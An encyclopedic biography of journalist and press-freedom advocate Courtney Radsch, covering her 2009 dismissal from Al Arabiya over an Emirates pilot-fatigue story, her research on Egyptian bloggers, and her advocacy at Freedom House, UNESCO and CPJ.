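# Courtney Radsch: career in journalism, press-freedom advocacy and technology policy

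## Early journalism and the 2009 dismissal from Al Arabiya

Courtney C. Radsch (born 1979) is an American journalist, scholar and advocate for free expression. She directs the Center for Media and Digital Governance at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington organisation that studies and campaigns against monopoly power. Earlier she worked in newsrooms in Beirut, Washington and Dubai, wrote a doctoral thesis and a book on Egyptian bloggers, and worked on press freedom for about a decade.

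Her newspaper career began in 2003 at the Daily Star, an English-language paper in Lebanon. She then worked in the Washington bureau of The New York Times until 2005, when she left to start her doctorate. In 2008 she joined the English website of Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned news channel in Dubai, but lost that job in October 2009. From 2010 to 2012 she worked at Freedom House, an American democracy and human-rights group. She was then a senior programme officer at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, according to WAN-IFRA's *Dr. Courtney Radsch*. By December 2020 she was advocacy director of the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation in New York, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Dr. Courtney C. Radsch Biography* (2020), which introduced her at a hearing on civic space. She held a fellowship at the University of California, Los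 Angeles, before her present post, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Courtney C. Radsch*.

WAN-IFRA's *Courtney C. Radsch*, a speaker biography from the world association of news publishers, lists a bachelor's in mass communication with highest honours from the University of California, Berkeley, a master's in foreign service from Georgetown University and a doctorate in international relations from American University. The Internet Governance Forum's conference biography, *Radsch Courtney (Ms), Freedom House, US*, describes her as still finishing the doctorate while at Freedom House, so she was already a doctoral student while working as a journalist in Dubai.

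Press freedom, the cause of much of her later work, is the ability of journalists to gather and publish news without censorship, punishment or violence. Its usual legal basis is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". The International Federation of Journalists' *Breaking the Chains* (2010), a review of the press in the Middle East, reprints the text. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals. The treaty binds governments, so an owner who blocks a story in his own newspaper does not violate it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Dubai, also had not signed it in 2009.

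A gatekeeper is a state or company that controls whether information reaches the public and on what terms. Examples include a ministry that licenses newspapers and a company that can order a story removed from its own website.

### Beirut, Washington and the move to Dubai

Radsch's first newspaper job was as a news editor at the Daily Star, though in 2000 she had co-written a piece for the Italian daily La Repubblica about online campaigning in that year's American primaries. At The New York Times she covered the 2004 elections, the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, politics and culture. Her articles in the arts pages included "Star-Spangled Fear, Across Two Centuries" (August 2004), about an exhibition on American responses to threats on home soil, and "Artist Looks for Her Native Iraq Behind Women's Veils" (March 2005).

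Between her work at the Times and in Dubai, she studied and freelanced. She wrote and edited for Devex, a news and recruitment site for aid workers. Her articles there included a guide to working in Darfur, the Sudanese region then at war.

Al Arabiya had opened its English website only in 2007. The site carried agency news and selected translations from the channel's Arabic pages, under the same editorial management as the Arabic site. Radsch oversaw its expansion and its integration into the larger newsroom. Her title is unclear. Later accounts call her managing editor, while Devex's *Courtney Radsch*, a profile written while she held the job, lists her as "associate editor and senior journalist". She wrote of "my English team" and of one of "my reporters", so she evidently ran the English desk day to day.

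### The Emirates story

On Sunday 4 October 2009 the Herald Sun, a Melbourne newspaper, reported that pilots at Emirates, Dubai's airline, were warning of dangerous fatigue. Gulf News' *Emirates slams paper for pilot fatigue report* described the evidence, which the Herald Sun had obtained under American freedom-of-information law. It included a formal complaint to the US and Australian aviation authorities, dated 21 December 2008, whose author claimed to write on behalf of Emirates pilots. In emails between pilots and executives, one senior pilot feared that the balance between commerce and safety was shifting the wrong way, and another complained of "micro-sleeps" while landing. The Herald Sun linked these warnings to an incident at Melbourne Airport in March 2009. The pilot of an Emirates Airbus carrying 275 passengers had slept three and a half hours in the previous day, and the plane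 had, by the newspaper's account, come within 70 centimetres of crashing.

Emirates rejected the report. Richard Vaughan, a senior vice-president, said that the crew in Melbourne had had a 24-hour layover, and that Australian investigators had found no evidence in their preliminary report that fatigue was a cause. He added that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had found the airline in compliance with the rules on flight and duty time. The Herald Sun said the FAA had no power to investigate a foreign carrier. The paper's serious allegations came from inside the airline, and no regulator had upheld them. Some later descriptions of the affair treated them as established. Index on Censorship's *UAE* (2009), for instance, credited Radsch with "uncovering breaches of safety", when she had followed up another newspaper's report of alleged breaches.

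Almost everything known about the next 24 hours at Al Arabiya comes from Radsch, whose first-person account appeared in Newswatch's *Journalist at Al Arabiya laid off for implicating Emirates Airlines* on 29 October, the day she left the country. She says one of her reporters asked that Sunday whether the site could cover the Australian story, and she judged it newsworthy and in the public interest. By her account, they asked the airline for comment, put the reply at the top of the article and gave it its own section. The article ran under both their names.

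The story had been online for about four hours when Dawood al-Shirian, the manager of AlArabiya.net, phoned Radsch and told her to remove it, without giving a reason. She refused to take it down without discussing its merits. Nakhle al-Hajj, who also had concerns, was willing to discuss it and asked whether she had spoken to a pilot or anyone else who could corroborate the report. She then interviewed an Emirates employee, who confirmed anonymously that fatigue was a problem and that crews were not getting the required rest between flights. Radsch added this to the story and tried to reach al-Shirian with fifteen calls, two text messages and an email, but he did not reply.

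Her colleagues on the Arabic side meanwhile told her that they had received an instruction months earlier to publish nothing about the airline. Nobody had passed it on to the English desk.

About six hours after publication, she gave in and took the article down because she feared that she and her reporter might face jail or a fine. An hour later she saw that two other Dubai outlets, Gulf News and Arabian Business, had run stories on the same report and the airline's denial, and she texted al-Shirian to tell him. She wanted to put her article back up, but she could not get into the publishing system from home and did not want to ask her reporter to take the risk.

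On Monday morning she emailed al-Shirian to object. About an hour later he and the head of human resources called her to a meeting and told her she was redundant with immediate effect, because the English website was being "restructured". Her residence visa depended on the job, and once the company cancelled the visa, she had 30 days to leave the UAE. Landlords commonly took rent in advance, in one to four cheques, so a tenant who had to leave at a month's notice could also lose the rent she had already paid, with no time to go to court.

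Radsch attributed the risk of prison or a fine to "the new media law", but no such law was in force. Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, a review of events in 2009, notes that the legislature had passed a draft in January which the president had still not signed by November. The old press law of 1980 did allow courts to jail journalists. A fine was a realistic fear, but prison was unlikely, since the prime minister had come out against it in 2007 and, according to the U.S. State Department's *2009 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2010), no journalist had gone to prison for defamation since.

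### Why she lost the job

Reporters Without Borders, the Paris-based press-freedom group, concluded in late October 2009 that Radsch had lost her job because of the article, and Index on Censorship reported the same a day later. These reports are weaker corroboration than they appear, because they and the Newswatch piece probably all rest on one witness, who had an obvious interest in how the story was told. The Reporters Without Borders notice has the same date and almost the same headline as the Newswatch piece, and the Index report follows the same outline.

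Al Arabiya attributed the dismissal to a restructuring. The timing makes that hard to believe, although the explanation is not absurd, since Dubai's economy was in trouble that year and companies were cutting staff. Radsch describes a meeting the morning after she defied the site's manager, with no notice, no other dismissals and no earlier talk of a reorganisation.

In January 2010, Rick Wallace reported in The Australian that Emirates denied putting any pressure on the channel and that the airline's public-relations firm had complained of unspecified inaccuracies. The denial may well be true, because if Al Arabiya's managers already had a standing rule against stories on the airline, Emirates would not have needed to intervene. Radsch did not say in her account who had made the rule, and that is probably the most important missing fact in the affair.

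Radsch's account is also consistent with a dismissal for insubordination, though that would not really separate the dismissal from the article. She refused a direct order for about two hours and then sent a written complaint to the man who gave it. Many managers would dismiss someone for that, whatever the article was about. But the order concerned this article and came without any editorial reason.

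Radsch regarded Gulf News as a state mouthpiece whose choices showed other editors what they could safely print, and Gulf News ran the story. Its article opened with the airline's rebuttal and gave Vaughan most of the second half, but it also repeated the micro-sleeps, the near-crash and the charge that Emirates put profits before lives. Radsch's own version also led with the airline's response. Unlike Gulf News, she cited an anonymous employee, but she added this only after al-Shirian had ordered the story down. The Gulf News article is therefore evidence against a general state ban on the subject that Sunday. It suggests that Al Arabiya was being more cautious than the authorities required, as an outlet has good reason to be when it cannot be sure what they will allow.

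### Formal censorship and pressure through the job

The UAE also had formal censorship, as a case from the same summer shows. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *UAE newspaper suspended, editor and publisher fined* (2009) describes the case of Emarat Al Youm, an Arabic daily that had alleged in 2006 that Warsan Stables gave its racehorses steroids. The company won a defamation case under the 1980 press law. On 1 July 2009 the Federal Supreme Court upheld a 20-day suspension of the newspaper and fines of 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400) each for its editor and its publisher's chief executive. The newspaper's website went blank. The law, the court and the penalty were all publicly known, and a press-freedom group could campaign against them.

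Radsch had nothing of the kind to appeal against. The pressure on her came through three ordinary relationships, starting with ownership. Sheikh Ahmed bin Saeed Al Maktoum, an uncle of Dubai's ruler, was both chairman of the Emirates Group and president of Dubai's Civil Aviation Authority, as Arya had reported some months earlier in *New head for corporate communication at Emirates*. TravelMole's *Emirates* (2009) quoted the Herald Sun as saying that he also sat on the board of the federal aviation regulator. An article about tired pilots therefore also concerned a member of the ruling family who was responsible for aviation in Dubai. The law forbade criticism of rulers, so the danger would have been clear to a manager without legal advice.

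Al-Shirian could order a subordinate to remove an article and could dismiss that subordinate the next day. For foreign staff, losing a job also put their residence at risk. Human Rights Watch reported that foreigners made up 83.5 per cent of the UAE's residents and nearly 99 per cent of its private-sector workforce, and that sponsorship laws gave employers "extraordinary power" over migrant workers. Radsch, with an American passport and two degrees, was in a far safer position than the construction labourers whom the organisation mainly had in mind, but her visa was tied to her job in the same way. The State Department found that most journalists in the country were foreigners who feared deportation and censored themselves extensively as a result.

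Radsch describes a ban on covering an entire company. Al-Shirian offered no reason specific to her article, such as thin sourcing or unfairness to the airline. This weakens the fair objection that she lost her job over an ordinary editorial dispute, not censorship, since editors drop stories every day and press freedom includes an owner's freedom to leave things out. The state was also involved, because its rules meant that she had to leave the country once she was dismissed.

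Later cases in the UAE look similar. Reporters Without Borders' *Ugandan journalist's damning account of UAE media censorship* (2014) describes how the English-language newspaper The National dismissed Yasin Kakande after six years, a few months after he published a book on migrant labour and media censorship. In 2022 the staff of the newspaper Al Roeya lost their jobs after a contentious story. According to Newslaundry (2022), the publisher, which belonged to the UAE president's brother, said it closed the print edition because of a new business venture with CNN. These cases don't establish what happened to Radsch in 2009, but they make it easier to doubt a commercial explanation given just after an awkward article.

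Pressure of this sort is also easy to overlook. The International Federation of Journalists praised the UAE for widening the boundaries of press freedom in its review of May 2009 to April 2010, which it drafted jointly with the region's journalists' unions. The review lists only one case in the UAE, the suspension of Emarat Al Youm, and does not name Radsch. Its scope did include dismissals, since the Tunisian list includes a radio journalist who lost her job over union activity.

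## Research on bloggers and political change in Egypt

In her doctoral research, Radsch studied how Egyptian bloggers used their freedom to publish, and whether this changed politics under Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president since 1981. An employer in Dubai could silence Radsch in those years by dismissing her, but the bloggers had no editor and no work visa to lose, so a government that wanted a post removed had to act against the bloggers themselves.

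### Citizen journalism and cyberactivism

Citizen journalism usually means the gathering and publishing of news by people who do not work for an established news organisation. Radsch defines it more narrowly as an "alternative and activist form of news gathering and reporting" that borrows professional journalists' methods but has other aims and earns its credibility in other ways. Cyberactivism is the use of blogs, social media and other internet tools to organise and to press political demands. In *Unveiling the Revolutionaries*, Radsch (2012) names citizen journalism, mobilisation and organisation as the three main facets of cyberactivism.

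Cyberactivism can occur without journalism, as when a Facebook group calls a strike but does no reporting. Radsch also distinguishes doing journalism from being a journalist. Someone who films a beating, for example, does journalism without becoming a journalist. She noted that Western media had begun to call bloggers in general journalists. In her account, cyberactivism and journalism merge where the state controls the news, because publishing what the state wants hidden is itself a political act.

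That merger makes the finding that citizen journalists were activists partly true by definition. Tom Isherwood, who wrote an Oxford thesis on Egyptian blogging, looked at the site of Wael Abbas, the best-known publisher of evidence against the police. Isherwood (2008), in *A new direction or more of the same?*, found "a stunning lack of activism" in the posts and quoted an analyst in Cairo who likened the site to a wire service. Abbas was still an activist by Radsch's definition, which is a defensible view of Mubarak's Egypt.

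### Three phases of Egyptian blogging

Radsch (2008), in *Core to Commonplace*, written while she worked at Al Arabiya, divided the short history of Egyptian blogs into three phases.

At the start of the experimentation phase, which ran from 2003 to 2005, Egypt had about three million internet users and only some 40 blogs. (Bloggers recalled 20 or 30 at the outset and perhaps 100 by 2004.) Most bloggers were bilingual people in their twenties, several worked in technology or translation, and they wrote mainly in English. Ahmad Gharbeia, who started in November 2003, was among the first to write in Arabic. He also wrote the Arabic Wikipedia entry for "blog" and promoted an Arabic word for it. Blogging was separate from street protest until December 2004, when hundreds of people stood silent outside Cairo's High Court with yellow stickers over their mouths. The stickers read "Kifaya", or "Enough",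 which became the name of a movement against Mubarak's rule that many early bloggers joined.

The activist phase followed in 2005 and 2006. Mubarak called a referendum for May 2005 on allowing more than one candidate in presidential elections. At a demonstration against it, security forces and hired thugs sexually assaulted women. The assaults and the arrest of several bloggers drew foreign reporters, who began to write about "bloggers" as a group. Egypt had about 400 blogs by then, and nearly three times as many a year later. Only about a tenth of the population was online, so al-Dustur, an opposition weekly, started printing a page about blogs.

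Radsch dates the turning point to 25 October 2006, during the Eid al-Fitr holiday, when gangs of men assaulted dozens of women in central Cairo while police looked on. Some bloggers at a nearby café ran out, took pictures and video, and posted them. For three days neither the authorities nor the news media acknowledged the attacks. Then Nawara Negm, who was on a television talk show to discuss something else, asked the host why there had been no coverage. The host looked into it, and the Egyptian and Arab media then covered the attacks.

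The third phase, diversification and fragmentation, began in late 2006 and was still going on when Radsch wrote. One directory listed at least 1,400 blogs by early 2007. Isherwood counted more than 34,000 Egyptian accounts at two hosting companies, but most were probably inactive, so all these counts are rough. The new bloggers included young members of the Muslim Brotherhood (Egypt's main Islamist movement), Coptic Christians, Baha'is, gay Egyptians and a woman writing about her search for a husband. Meanwhile, Kifaya fell apart and the state retaliated. Police arrested Kareem Amer in November 2006, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison for insulting Islam and the president. Radsch describes him as the first blogger arrested for his writing rather than for protesting in the street.

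Activists also began using Facebook in this phase. Workers in the industrial town of Mahalla el-Kubra planned a strike for 6 April 2008, and a Facebook group calling for a general strike in sympathy gathered 70,000 members. Radsch considered the day a success. Isherwood was less positive, writing that the general strike never materialised, though bloggers won considerable publicity for the workers' own dramatic strike in Mahalla. A second call, for a strike on Mubarak's birthday, 4 May, failed. Radsch concluded that online campaigns also need traditional organising.

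### The thesis and the book

In her dissertation, *Digital Dissidence and Political Change*, Radsch used Egypt to study how blogs and social media affect politics in an authoritarian state. She must have received her doctorate after 17 May 2012, because her paper of that date describes her as a doctoral candidate and lists the dissertation as forthcoming under the title "The Revolution Will Be Blogged".

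Radsch used ethnography, studying the bloggers through close and lengthy contact with them. She treated their online and offline lives as parts of one world, so she followed what they published and interviewed them in Cairo. In *Cyberactivism and Citizen Journalism in Egypt*, the book that grew out of the thesis, Radsch (2016) discusses how she gained access through *wasta*, the Arabic word for personal connections, and an online version of it. These introductions probably led her more readily to well-connected activists than to a blogger posting poems from a provincial town.

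Radsch's central claim is that blogs and social media change what people can potentially say and do, but that the results depend on how activists combine those tools with other forms of protest. The Eid assaults are a fair example. The café bloggers put their footage online at once, but it had no effect on the national news for three days, until Negm asked about it during a television appearance.

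### Certification and three Arabic terms

In the study of protest, certification is recognition by an outside authority that gives standing to an actor or a claim. Radsch applied the concept to events in 2005, when Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders and the Committee to Protect Journalists (her employer by the time the book appeared) began to treat bloggers as citizen journalists. An arrested blogger could then expect the same press releases and lobbying as an arrested reporter. Newspapers could also certify bloggers, and Radsch counts even plagiarism as certification, because an editor who copies from a blog has judged its content worth publishing.

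Recognition also made bloggers easier to find. One told Radsch that things had been easier when the security forces did not know who the bloggers were.

In the thesis she proposed revising the concept of certification because software had begun to do some of the certifying. Her 2012 paper explains that this happens because new users tend to link to accounts that already have many links, which makes those accounts prominent. Journalists then quote them, and the coverage brings more links. Early adopters who stayed active therefore kept their lead for years.

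She also proposed three new mechanisms with Arabic names. *Asabiyah* is group solidarity, which the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun used to explain why some dynasties hold together and others collapse. Her likeliest example is the campaigns for jailed colleagues, in which bloggers of opposing politics put up "free" banners and posted messages that prisoners had smuggled out on paper. *Ijma'* is consensus, which in Islamic law means the agreement of scholars on a question. The defence of Kareem Amer would fit, since nearly all the bloggers she interviewed expressed solidarity with him, though the Islamists among them were more ambivalent. Isherwood saw much less agreement, and wrote that Amer's insults to the Prophet and his companions left many bloggers reluctant to defend him.

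*Isnad* is the chain of named transmitters by which Muslim scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Online, the equivalent would be a trail of links or reposts. Danya Bashir, a Libyan student in the UAE, sent reports of her country's 2011 uprising to commentators with tens of thousands of followers, such as Mona Eltahawy. When they passed her posts on, their readers had a reason to trust someone they had never heard of. Isnad seems the most useful of the three terms because it describes how an unknown source becomes credible one step at a time, while the other two describe solidarity and consensus, which already had names in the study of social movements.

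### The Emad al-Kabir video

In January 2006 Emad al-Kabir, a 21-year-old minibus driver in Cairo, stepped in when two plainclothes policemen were fighting with his cousin. The officers took him to a police station, beat him and raped him with a stick. One of them had the attack filmed on his phone so they could send the clip to other local drivers and humiliate him further.

The clip went from phone to phone for most of a year. Isherwood reports that a blogger using the name Demagh MAK received it in November 2006 and posted it, and that Abbas and others then picked it up. Faris's 2010 University of Pennsylvania dissertation on Egyptian digital activism, *Revolutions Without Revolutionaries?*, dates Abbas's post to December and credits it with setting off the press coverage. Radsch's 2008 article mentions only Abbas. Isherwood's order of events seems more likely, because Faris himself cites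 a newspaper article from 27 November in connection with the case. If so, credit went to Abbas, who was already famous, much as Radsch's account of links and press attention would predict.

Abbas did not know who the victim was. Wael Abdel Fattah, a reporter at the independent newspaper El-Fagr, tracked al-Kabir down and interviewed him, and al-Kabir agreed to name the officers and pursue the case. Al-Masry al-Youm, an independent daily, published a photograph of one accused officer in late December. In January 2007 a court sentenced al-Kabir himself to three months in prison for "resisting authorities" during the incident. His sentence caused further outrage, and the independent papers began to cover torture as a subject in its own right. Al-Masry al-Youm reported 16 cases of torture in police stations in July 2007 alone. In November a court sentenced two officers to three years in prison,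 and the video was critical evidence.

YouTube, an American company, removed Abbas's torture videos, which were evidence against the Egyptian police, because they were so graphic. It restored his account after bloggers campaigned against the decision.

The case fits Radsch's argument well. The recording existed for ten months and only harmed al-Kabir until particular people acted on it. But the bloggers share the credit with the reporter who found al-Kabir and with al-Kabir himself, who was brave enough to testify. They also depended on the policemen having filmed themselves. The bloggers' own contribution was probably to be the first to publish a story that newspapers would not risk.

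Faris found that bloggers and reporters divided the work in a similar way in 2007, when soldiers moved onto al-Qursaya, a poor island in the Nile. The independent papers had the story early but would not name the army, which was off limits to the press. According to the blogger Mina Zakry, a reporter at Al-Masry al-Youm gave him the file, and he published the material that the paper could not.

### Women in the 2011 uprisings

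Radsch wrote her 2012 study for the Baker Institute, a policy centre at Rice University. She interviewed women activists from Arab countries, chiefly Egypt, Tunisia, Libya, Bahrain and Yemen, and compared their accounts with surveys of internet use. Her main finding was that these women acted as a bridge to the international media by supplying footage, explaining events in English and checking foreign broadcasters' coverage. In Libya, where fighting made the streets especially dangerous, online work also let women take part from home.

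Maria al-Mansani, who ran a blog on human rights in Yemen, described how footage spread there. Fewer than 2 per cent of Yemenis were online when the uprising began. People filmed events on their phones and took the files to an internet café in the city, where they uploaded them to Facebook in bulk. Other activists sorted the clips and passed them to blogs, Twitter and Al Jazeera. Villagers who had a satellite dish but no internet could then watch what was happening in their own community.

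This is good evidence of how a small online population can reach a large audience. It can't show how often such efforts work, because Radsch chose women who were already prominent, so the many whose videos nobody picked up are missing. She reports that women were only a third of the region's Facebook users, compared with half worldwide. She also reports that some women used aliases to hide their activism from their fathers and brothers, which made journalists slower to trust them.

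### Did blogging cause political change?

Radsch rejects technological determinism, the idea that a technology produces particular social results by itself. In *Blogging in Egypt* (2008), an essay first printed in a magazine in 2007, she warned that there were "few mechanisms to translate online discontent into real political change". By contrast, the activist Wael Ghonim told CNN two days before Mubarak fell in February 2011 that to free a society you should "just give them Internet access". *Cyberactivism in the Egyptian Revolution* (2011) opens with his remark and argues that online activism and citizen journalism "tilted the balance".

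Radsch made stronger claims after the uprising. In the 2016 book's chapter on the youth movement, she argues that young Egyptians used new media to "lay the groundwork" for Mubarak's removal. She has an advantage over most writers on 2011 in that she was interviewing these activists in Cairo years earlier, and did not select them because the revolution had made them famous. But she has no comparison to test whether Mubarak would have fallen without them, given the strikes, the years of police violence and the army's eventual decision to let him go. Close observation of activists can only show how they worked. Her claim about "groundwork" is also hard to disprove, since almost any earlier activism can count as groundwork.

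The publisher's page for Radsch's book carries endorsements, including one from Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Other researchers' work on the same events is a better check on her argument. Isherwood concluded that blogging had mostly sped up changes that satellite television and the opposition press had already begun. He made an exception for age, because blogs gave young members of the Muslim Brotherhood a new way to challenge their leaders in public.

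Faris came closer to Radsch's position. He argued that social media could set off a cascade of information when independent newspapers and organisers on the ground took part, and that the state could no longer control the news as it once had. But he did not think these tools could overcome a determined state's capacity for repression. His best evidence comes from two almost identical strikes that activists called on 6 April 2008 and 6 April 2009. The results differed sharply, and the second showed the limits of online organising. Mubarak lost power within ten months of April 2010, when Faris finished writing, but this does not necessarily refute his argument, because the state may not have been so determined once the army stood aside.

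Radsch's figures for 2011 are also evidence against a simple link between internet access and revolution. About 57 per cent of people in Bahrain were online, compared with 36 per cent in Tunisia, 26 per cent in Egypt and under 10 per cent in Libya and Yemen, yet only Bahrain's government survived. Five countries prove little, especially since NATO bombed government forces in Libya and Saudi troops entered Bahrain to support the monarchy. Radsch argues that the size of the online audience mattered less than who was in it, above all journalists and people with power. This is plausible, and it attributes much of the outcome to Al Jazeera and foreign governments rather than to the internet.

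She claimed in the thesis that her mechanisms apply well beyond Egypt. The relay to satellite television also occurred in Tunisia and Yemen, which supports her claim. The activist phase probably applies less well elsewhere. In a 2008 article, she called Egypt distinct from its neighbours, where most blogs were personal. Egypt also had an independent press willing to follow up what bloggers found, and it blocked very few websites, while Tunisia ran one of the world's most repressive censorship systems.

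The repression that followed the army's removal of President Mohamed Morsi in 2013 is a harder problem for the argument. In a podcast interview summarised in the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Courtney Radsch Discusses Citizen Journalism in Egypt*, Radsch said that before 2011 Egyptian law had not anticipated the internet, which left more room for expression online than off. She said that this advantage "has completely turned around" and that pervasive surveillance has left no space for independent journalism. This is consistent with her rejection of determinism, since the same tools served the state once it had learned to use them, but it means that the opening she studied depended partly on the government's slowness to adapt.

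It also limits one of the book's more striking findings, that arrests and torture spurred young Egyptians to further activism. Under Mubarak, most jailed bloggers got out fairly soon, often with a larger following. The effect was uneven even then, and the blogger known as Sandmonkey stopped writing for a time because he feared the security services had identified him. In 2012 Radsch thought it unlikely that women would ever retreat from the political space they had won online. One of her main examples was Esraa Abdel Fattah, the "Facebook girl" who had helped launch the group for the April 2008 strike. The authorities arrested Abdel Fattah in October 2019 on terrorism allegations and held her without trial.

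## Press-freedom advocacy at Freedom House, UNESCO and CPJ

In 2010 Radsch began working for the kind of organisation whose recognition had given Egypt's bloggers some protection. She managed a freedom of expression campaign at Freedom House until 2012, then joined UNESCO's freedom of expression section, where she still worked in November 2013. In *Courtney Radsch Joins GNI's Academic Constituency*, a Global Network Initiative notice from July 2021, she says she was CPJ's advocacy and communications director "for seven years". She therefore probably started there in 2014. She left between December 2020, when she testified to Congress for CPJ, and July 2021.

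### Blasphemy laws

Radsch edited *Policing Belief*, Freedom House's study of laws that punish insults to religion, published on 21 October 2010. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Greece, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Poland. In the press release, republished by IFEX (2010), a network of free-expression groups, Radsch argued that such laws inherently violate free expression because they protect institutions and doctrines from debate. Freedom House found that governments used the laws disproportionately against religious minorities, but also to impose a narrow reading of doctrine on the majority. It also found that the laws led to arbitrary arrests and torture, and that people in Pakistan and Egypt often accused others of blasphemy to settle personal scores.

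Radsch thought it more surprising that most of the people affected were Muslims. The choice of countries partly explains this, since five of the seven have Muslim majorities. Her point still mattered because the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a group of mostly Muslim states, wanted a binding international ban on "defamation of religions", and the study provided evidence that such laws hurt Muslims too. Support for the idea at the UN was already falling each year, so little of that decline can be attributed to the study.

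Because all seven countries enforce such laws, comparing them also can't show how much of the abuse comes from the laws and how much from the governments. Blasphemy laws still exist in at least 89 countries, home to 57 per cent of the world's people, according to Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025). That count includes laws against hurting religious feelings that work as blasphemy laws in practice.

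### The UNESCO report

At UNESCO, Radsch coordinated strategy in the Arab region and edited the organisation's main publication on the press, according to her biography for RightsCon, a digital-rights conference. UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2014) covers the freedom, pluralism, independence and safety of the media. Treating these separately is useful because a newspaper can be legally free and still print only what its owner allows. The report's main finding was that technology, and to a lesser extent the financial crisis, had disrupted all four. Technology had enabled citizen journalism and new independent outlets but upset the economic structure of older news organisations.

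Radsch edited the report, with Rachel Pollack as associate editor and support from Sweden. A disclaimer attributes the opinions to the authors and not to UNESCO, whose members include governments that jail journalists. UNESCO released the report in March 2014 and formally launched it in New York in July. Before the launch, the director-general, Irina Bokova, called for better national laws and more training for journalists (UN News, *UNESCO highlights freedom of expression, media development in new report*, 2014).

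### Working with governments at CPJ

At CPJ, Radsch sought decisions from people who had no obligation to help her. She led missions to more than a dozen countries and to UN bodies, signed joint letters with other groups and asked politicians for meetings. Some of these efforts achieved little. In May 2017 Greg Gianforte, a candidate for Congress from Montana, body-slammed the Guardian reporter Ben Jacobs. His settlement with Jacobs included $50,000 for CPJ. Radsch asked to meet Gianforte to find out whether he was serious about wanting some good to come of the incident, and CPJ met him on 5 October. The headline in CPJ's list of her articles describes the meeting as "disappointingly brief".

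In 2019, the British government launched a campaign for media freedom under its foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt. Radsch wrote in an article for CPJ (2020) that the organisation had doubted the campaign would be more than a "feel-good" exercise. It joined anyway because the United States was retreating from its traditional support for press freedom and someone else had to take the lead.

Britain and Canada also set up a panel of legal experts, whose first report, by the human rights lawyer Amal Clooney, appeared in February 2020. Clooney proposed targeted sanctions, meaning travel bans and asset freezes on named people or companies, against those who murder or arbitrarily jail journalists. She also wanted governments to use them against internet shutdowns (Tobitt, 2020, *Amal Clooney media freedom report urges sanctions to 'punish and deter' attacks*). Her model was the "Magnitsky" laws, named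 after a Russian lawyer who died in prison in 2009 after exposing official corruption.

CPJ endorsed the sanctions proposal. The attraction of sanctions is that one government can impose them without waiting for the UN Security Council or an international court. But each government also chooses its own targets, and it will probably be slow to sanction an ally. It is also uncertain whether sanctions deter anyone. Elizabeth Wilmshurst raised that question at the launch meeting, Chatham House's *The Use of Sanctions to Protect Journalists*, and CPJ repeated, without offering evidence, Clooney's claim that sanctions deter copycats.

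The panel's work on emergency visas had a clearer result. Journalists in danger often can't wait months for an ordinary visa, so a report by the lawyer Can Yeginsu recommended that governments give them priority. CPJ contributed to the recommendations through the initiative's advisory network, then endorsed the report and campaigned for it. Radsch spoke on a panel marking its release. The Czech Republic later undertook to create such a visa. CPJ was one of several contributors, and its endorsement was not independent, but co-operating helped it achieve a result that a sceptical press release would not have.

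### The December 2020 testimony

In July 2020 Radsch testified before the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a congressional body, about attacks on reporters at American protests. On 9 December she appeared by video before the House Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on Africa and global human rights.

Witnesses at such a hearing have five minutes to speak, but their longer written statements go into the official record, and congressional staff can use wording from them in bills and letters. Radsch's statement, *Testimony of Dr. Courtney C. Radsch* (2020), combined CPJ's figures with individual cases. CPJ had counted at least 248 journalists in prison in each of the previous four years. In 2019, about two-thirds of them faced charges of crimes against the state, including terrorism. One of the individual cases was that of Azimjon Askarov, who had reported on abuses by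 the authorities in Kyrgyzstan and was serving a life sentence when he died in July 2020, of what his wife suspected was Covid-19.

The statement ends with eleven recommendations. Radsch asked members of Congress to stop attacking news media for critical coverage and to avoid the term "fake news". She wanted them to speak up for imprisoned journalists, hold hearings on threats in each region and press American embassies to do more. She also sought emergency visas or asylum for journalists in danger, and a legal framework for exports of technology that can be used to spy on them. Elsewhere, she urged the incoming Biden administration to publish the intelligence findings on the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, the Washington Post columnist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018, and to impose sanctions on everyone involved.

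She chose four requests to make in her five minutes, according to the transcript (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *International Human Rights and the Closing Civic Space*, 2023). The first was to pass the bipartisan Protecting Human Rights During Pandemic Act. The others were public support for a free press, help for fleeing journalists and independence for US-funded broadcasters. She said these broadcasters had been the first or only source of information on Covid-19 in some countries. Later, answering a question about elections, she named Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as the first outlet to report on Covid-19 in Belarus.

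That Congress had less than four weeks left and did not pass the pandemic bill. In February 2021, the Biden administration published the Khashoggi assessment and imposed sanctions on several Saudis but not on the crown prince, which illustrates the problem with leaving sanctions to governments that have allies to protect. Many others had demanded that the assessment be published, so its publication is little evidence of the effect of one hearing.

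Karen Bass, who chaired the hearing, asked what effect American attacks on the press were having abroad. Radsch replied that talk of false news had "ricocheted around the world" and that governments were now writing it into law. CPJ's count of journalists imprisoned on false-news charges had risen from one in 2012 to 30 in 2019. The count doesn't show whether American rhetoric influenced those governments, and several of them had little need of an American example.

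### Private companies as censors

Another witness, Joanne Lin of Amnesty International, told the subcommittee that Facebook had complied with 95 per cent of the Vietnamese government's censorship requests in 2020. Radsch had been writing about such arrangements for five years. In CPJ's *Privatizing censorship in fight against extremism is risk to press freedom* (2015), she described how governments alarmed by Islamic State had begun pushing online platforms to remove "extremist" material.

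Her argument is mainly about procedure. A government that wants something removed would normally need a law that defines the offence and a court to apply it. If it pressures a company instead, the company removes the material under its own terms of service, and nobody has to prove that it was illegal. The person whose work is removed has no judgment to appeal against, as at Al Arabiya in 2009. The company must also decide what terrorism is. Radsch wrote that Facebook had no clear definition, and a company official told her that it looked at whether a group used violence to achieve its mission.

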